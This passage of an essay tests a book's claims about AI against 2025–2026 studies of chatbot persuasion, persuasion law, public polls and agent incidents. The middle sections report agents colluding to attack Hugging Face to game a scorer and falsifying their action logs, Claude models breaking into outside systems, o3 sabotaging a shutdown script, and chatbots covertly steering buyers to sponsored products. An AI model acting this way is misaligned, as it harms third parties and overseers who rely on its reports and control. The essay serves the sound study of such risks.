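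Both experiments used little information about participants compared with the years of records that Rosenberg expects platforms to hold. Richer profiles might help more, but only if they are accurate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

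### Testing the loop itself

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Rosenberg's loop, because even the chatbots without personal data read and answered each reply, which is a text version of the loop. A better test is to compare a conversation with a message that can't react. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran this test, and found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. These results support Rosenberg's view that interactive media are more powerful, although a conversation also has room for more arguments than a short message, which may explain part of the difference.

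They also built something close to his controller. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too alike.

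Rosenberg worries most about systems that also read the body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested one with 24 people in virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations, of six to eight minutes each, with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

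Before they knew, participants in this small study rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, against 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

But it isn't clear that the chatbot had read anyone's feelings. Wei and colleagues switched on the readings and the instructions together, so either could have contributed. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heartbeat readings would help settle this.

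*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), adds the other missing element, repeated contact over time. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but at about the same rate in all three groups. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

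People revealed more about themselves each day, and this increase was faster with the chatbot that remembered them. That matters for the loop because a system designed to sell something could use those disclosures, although the chatbots in this study were not selling anything.

None of these experiments combines a persuasive goal, live readings of the user's emotions and months of contact. So Rosenberg's continuity asymmetry, in which a system slowly learns what works on one person, remains untested. A university would struggle to get ethical approval for a proper test, but a company with a popular chatbot would already have the users and records.

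### A chatbot with a sponsor

The simplest version of Rosenberg's warning, about a chatbot with a commercial goal, has stronger evidence behind it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 e-book readers chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%.

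The chat window made little difference unless the chatbot was given a goal. Five models from different companies had similar effects. In the group with the openly persuasive instructions, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. The models often tailored their pitch to the reader, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the books they weren't promoting and describing those books flatly.

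Participants had little at stake, however. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, only about a third in any group kept the book, although the average title cost $7.40. People who care that little about which book they get are probably easy to steer, so the result may not carry over to cars or mortgages.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When they gave the model a hidden goal, it could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful.

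### Rosenberg's proposals and current law

Rosenberg's proposals have become stricter and more detailed. In 2023 he asked regulators, at a minimum, to ban platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. As an example, he suggested barring them from tracking emotional reactions through the voice, face or other biometrics. In the augmented reality paper he repeats the call for a ban on persuasive feedback loops and adds several other rules:

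- Platforms should not keep the data they collect on where users go and what they do.
- The law should limit the tracking and use of emotional data, and platforms should tell users whenever they monitor it.
- Virtual products placed in real surroundings as advertising should look different from real ones, for instance by glowing.
- Virtual salespeople should look different from human ones, announce when they are promoting something, and name the sponsor.
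- AI agents should not copy a user's own face, voice, gestures or speech patterns to win trust.

Rosenberg (2026) sets out his strictest limits in a January 2026 essay for Elon University. He argues that AI agents should not use a closed loop to talk people into anything they haven't explicitly asked for help with. Even when they ask, he would allow it only for medical, health and educational uses, case by case, with the user opting in. He wants agents to disclose when they speak for a third party, but would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

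A ban on persuasive loops would be hard to write. By Rosenberg's definition, a sales chatbot closes the loop whenever it answers a customer's objection, so a literal ban would cover nearly all selling by chatbot. He may want that, given his view of conversational advertising. A ban on using data on people's faces, voices and heartbeats to persuade them would be narrower and easier to enforce, since inspectors could check what data a system receives. But it would not have covered the sponsored books, which the chatbots promoted using text alone.

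The book experiment also suggests that Rosenberg is right not to rely on disclosure. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without labels. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share to 40.7% but made the promotion much harder to spot.

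The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulative AI, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". They distinguish the harm of the process, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from the harm of the outcome. Rosenberg wants to ban a process, whereas Article 5 depends on the outcome, so the invisible salespeople in the coffeehouse might escape it if the man ends up with a decent car at a fair price. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but that ban doesn't extend to shops.

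American state laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with other dangers. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, with extra protections for children. Neither law bans the persuasive feedback loop, and a chatbot that identifies itself as AI can still steer an adult toward a sponsor's product.

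## How the book's claims stand against the AI of 2025 and 2026

When *Arrival Mind* came out in 2020, readers could not check most of its claims. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, and some agents had broken into real companies' systems. There is now evidence on four of the book's claims: that AI knows people without being like them, that it will put its own interests first, that people won't shut it down, and that people don't fear an AI built on Earth.

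### Knowing people without being like them

The best evidence that AI can know people comes from Centaur, a model that predicts what they will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments. The records covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The researchers kept some participants out of the training data, then checked how much probability the model gave to those participants' actual choices.

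On average, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64% (a geometric mean, converted from the paper's scores). Models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments gave it about 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave it about 56%. Centaur still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, and its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better after the extra training.

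That doesn't mean Centaur thinks like a human. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such results, notes that Centaur's creators offer it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they take matching behaviour to indicate matching mechanisms. But the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur, which predicts people very well in familiar experiments, could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven.

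Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got closer to the mechanism by tracing which parts of a model became active as it worked. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they describe how Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side. One estimated the rough size of the answer, say between 88 and 97. The other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The only number that fits both is 95. The schoolbook method is instead to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9.

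When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and to do arithmetic by whatever method training produced. This is a small example of what Rosenberg meant by knowing humans without being human. It also supports his claim that we don't understand these systems, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't understand most of what its models do.

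But people also misdescribe their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. And some of what researchers find inside models resembles human thinking. Changde Du and colleagues, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), repeatedly gave AI models three objects and asked for the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions that the models seemed to use. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions behind human answers.

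So the claim that AI "never thinks like us" is too strong, but Rosenberg's argument doesn't depend on it. It rests on the claim that human data won't give a machine human values, and a machine could sort animals from food exactly as we do without caring about either.

### Recklessness and self-preservation

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit known weaknesses in software, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates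 AI systems.

Some agents acted against self-preservation by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or end their run, because the results might help the others. One was told to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". A few were reluctant, and one wrote that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget. But the volunteers often believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

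Rosenberg's villain is a single, selfish "he", whereas the agents in METR's account acted as a group, helping each other and disregarding the people who had set the rules. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The group also reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have, however long it ran. In 2017 Rosenberg had recommended that humans form this sort of swarm to defend themselves against AI.

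The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the inquiry, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

Anthropic found something similar in its own models, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Anthropic blames two faults: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers edited the record of the worst case to make it clearer that the targets were real,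 Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. It stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

In these incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but METR has also agreed to investigate.

There is some evidence of models resisting shutdown. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Even this could have been a means of finishing the maths problems, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

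The 2026 incidents therefore give little reassurance about later systems. An agent that expects its run to end within days has little reason to prolong it, but a project lasting years would give it a much better one. METR's inquiry also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. One of its investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last.

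Builders can apparently reduce the recklessness. Anthropic simulated its worst incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Thirty percent is still a lot, and the company isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Its tests before release had missed the problem.

On current evidence, Rosenberg was probably wrong about the motive. It makes little difference to the companies whose systems the agents broke into.

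### Who can pull the plug?

In the poem, people plan to pull the plug if the AI turns on them, but they fail. In June 2026, a US government order did lead Anthropic to shut off access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

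The government feared that a way around Fable's safeguards could help people make cyberweapons. Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses that the government already knew about. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), selected American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department then lifted the order, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on 1 July.

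This shows that people can switch off a leading AI model quickly, but it was about the easiest case possible. Anthropic controlled access to the models. They were new, so few customers could have built much around them, and other companies sold alternatives. Nobody reported that either model resisted. The order wouldn't have worked on an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines, because no company can recall all the copies.

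Even so, the pressure to bring the models back began immediately. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Security teams abroad had lost a tool for finding flaws in their systems, and the European Union had lost Mythos days after Anthropic offered it access. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) predicted that other countries would conclude they shouldn't build their future on American AI. If they build their own instead, Washington will be able to shut off fewer of the models in use.

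Dependence is growing in ordinary life too, though it is still far from relying on AI to run the farms. TechSpot reported that 27% of Americans in a March 2026 poll said they never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. In the same poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people whom they would trust to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than humans. About 81% wanted both AI and a human, and only 3% wanted AI alone. Most people seem to share Rosenberg's wish for a human in the loop, at least in what they tell pollsters.

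A better test of the poem would be an order to shut down an AI that a hospital or power grid couldn't easily do without. Officials might then be afraid to switch it off, with good reason, because doing so could kill people. Operators should prepare for that before connecting the system, by keeping a working substitute and practising the changeover.

The law on who may give such an order is also unsettled. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. It mentions the recently introduced AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for powerful models, so it was unclear even which models the framework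 covers.

### Are people afraid?

Rosenberg's paradox depends on people being too relaxed about AI. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

It is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen, and the poll followed a run of news about rogue agents. But Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the latest Pew Research Center survey among them, people who felt more concerned than excited outnumbered those who felt more excited than concerned by more than five to one. In 2021 the ratio was about two to one, so Rosenberg's case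 was stronger when he wrote the book.

The change has differed by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of American liberals with that worry at 42% in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while conservatives stayed at about 45%. YouGov surveys a panel of people who signed up to take part, a method Roser distrusts, though the comparison between years is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

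When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This result fits Rosenberg's later campaign against manipulation better than it fits the alien in his poem.

Fear also doesn't stop people from using AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. In the poem, regret comes too late, after people have accepted the convenience, but here people seem to have both at once. Rosenberg could fairly say that fear is useless if it changes nothing, but the public wants action. In the September poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

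None of these surveys tests the paradox itself, which compares AI with aliens. The nearest evidence is against it. In a 2021 Pew survey, only about one American in ten considered UFOs a major threat to national security. But a confirmed fleet on its way here would presumably alarm more people than UFO sightings do. A pollster could test the paradox directly by asking half of a sample about the fleet and the other half about AI.

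### Is "alien" the right word?

Other writers have also used the comparison, which goes back at least to Hawking and his co-authors in 2014. There is no evidence that the writers below took it from Rosenberg.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". He means that AI, though made by people, reaches decisions in ways foreign to us. His best example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and played a move in the match that expert commentators first took for a mistake. People had largely ignored that kind of move in well over two thousand years of playing Go.

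Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make a more frightening version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training can leave a system with preferences nobody chose. A chatbot's human manner doesn't reassure them, because an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Rosenberg's line about knowing humans is similar, but their argument also explains why sounding human is poor evidence of being like us. Training on human text rewards a model for sounding human whatever is going on inside.

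Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject this way of talking in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also gather and reorganise what many people know. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers without having any goals. Centaur fits their view well, because its skill at predicting people comes from records that people left behind. Their view is less convincing for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents spent days looking for a way in, which print and markets don't do. Farrell and his colleagues could answer that bureaucracies also pursue targets in ways nobody intended, and that we control those with rules and institutions.

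Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should stop treating AI as a separate species. They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. That would leave time for ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The 2026 incidents partly support their view. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, which is an engineering problem with a known solution. But OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. This weakens the comparison with electricity, which does not look for ways around its safeguards.

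In *Gentleness and the Artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what we might owe an AI with a mind so unlike ours. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears he lived among in Alaska and was eventually killed by one. Carlsmith accepts that AI may be dangerous too, but he thinks people meeting a new kind of mind should also be curious about it and careful not to mistreat it, since they may be able to wrong it.

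Rosenberg's comparison leaves out whether an AI could have experiences, although his second picture book comes close to raising the question. The omission matters most when builders test, alter or delete an AI. Doing so is a sensible precaution if the system has no experiences, but if it can suffer, the builders would need to justify their actions to the AI as well as to their customers.
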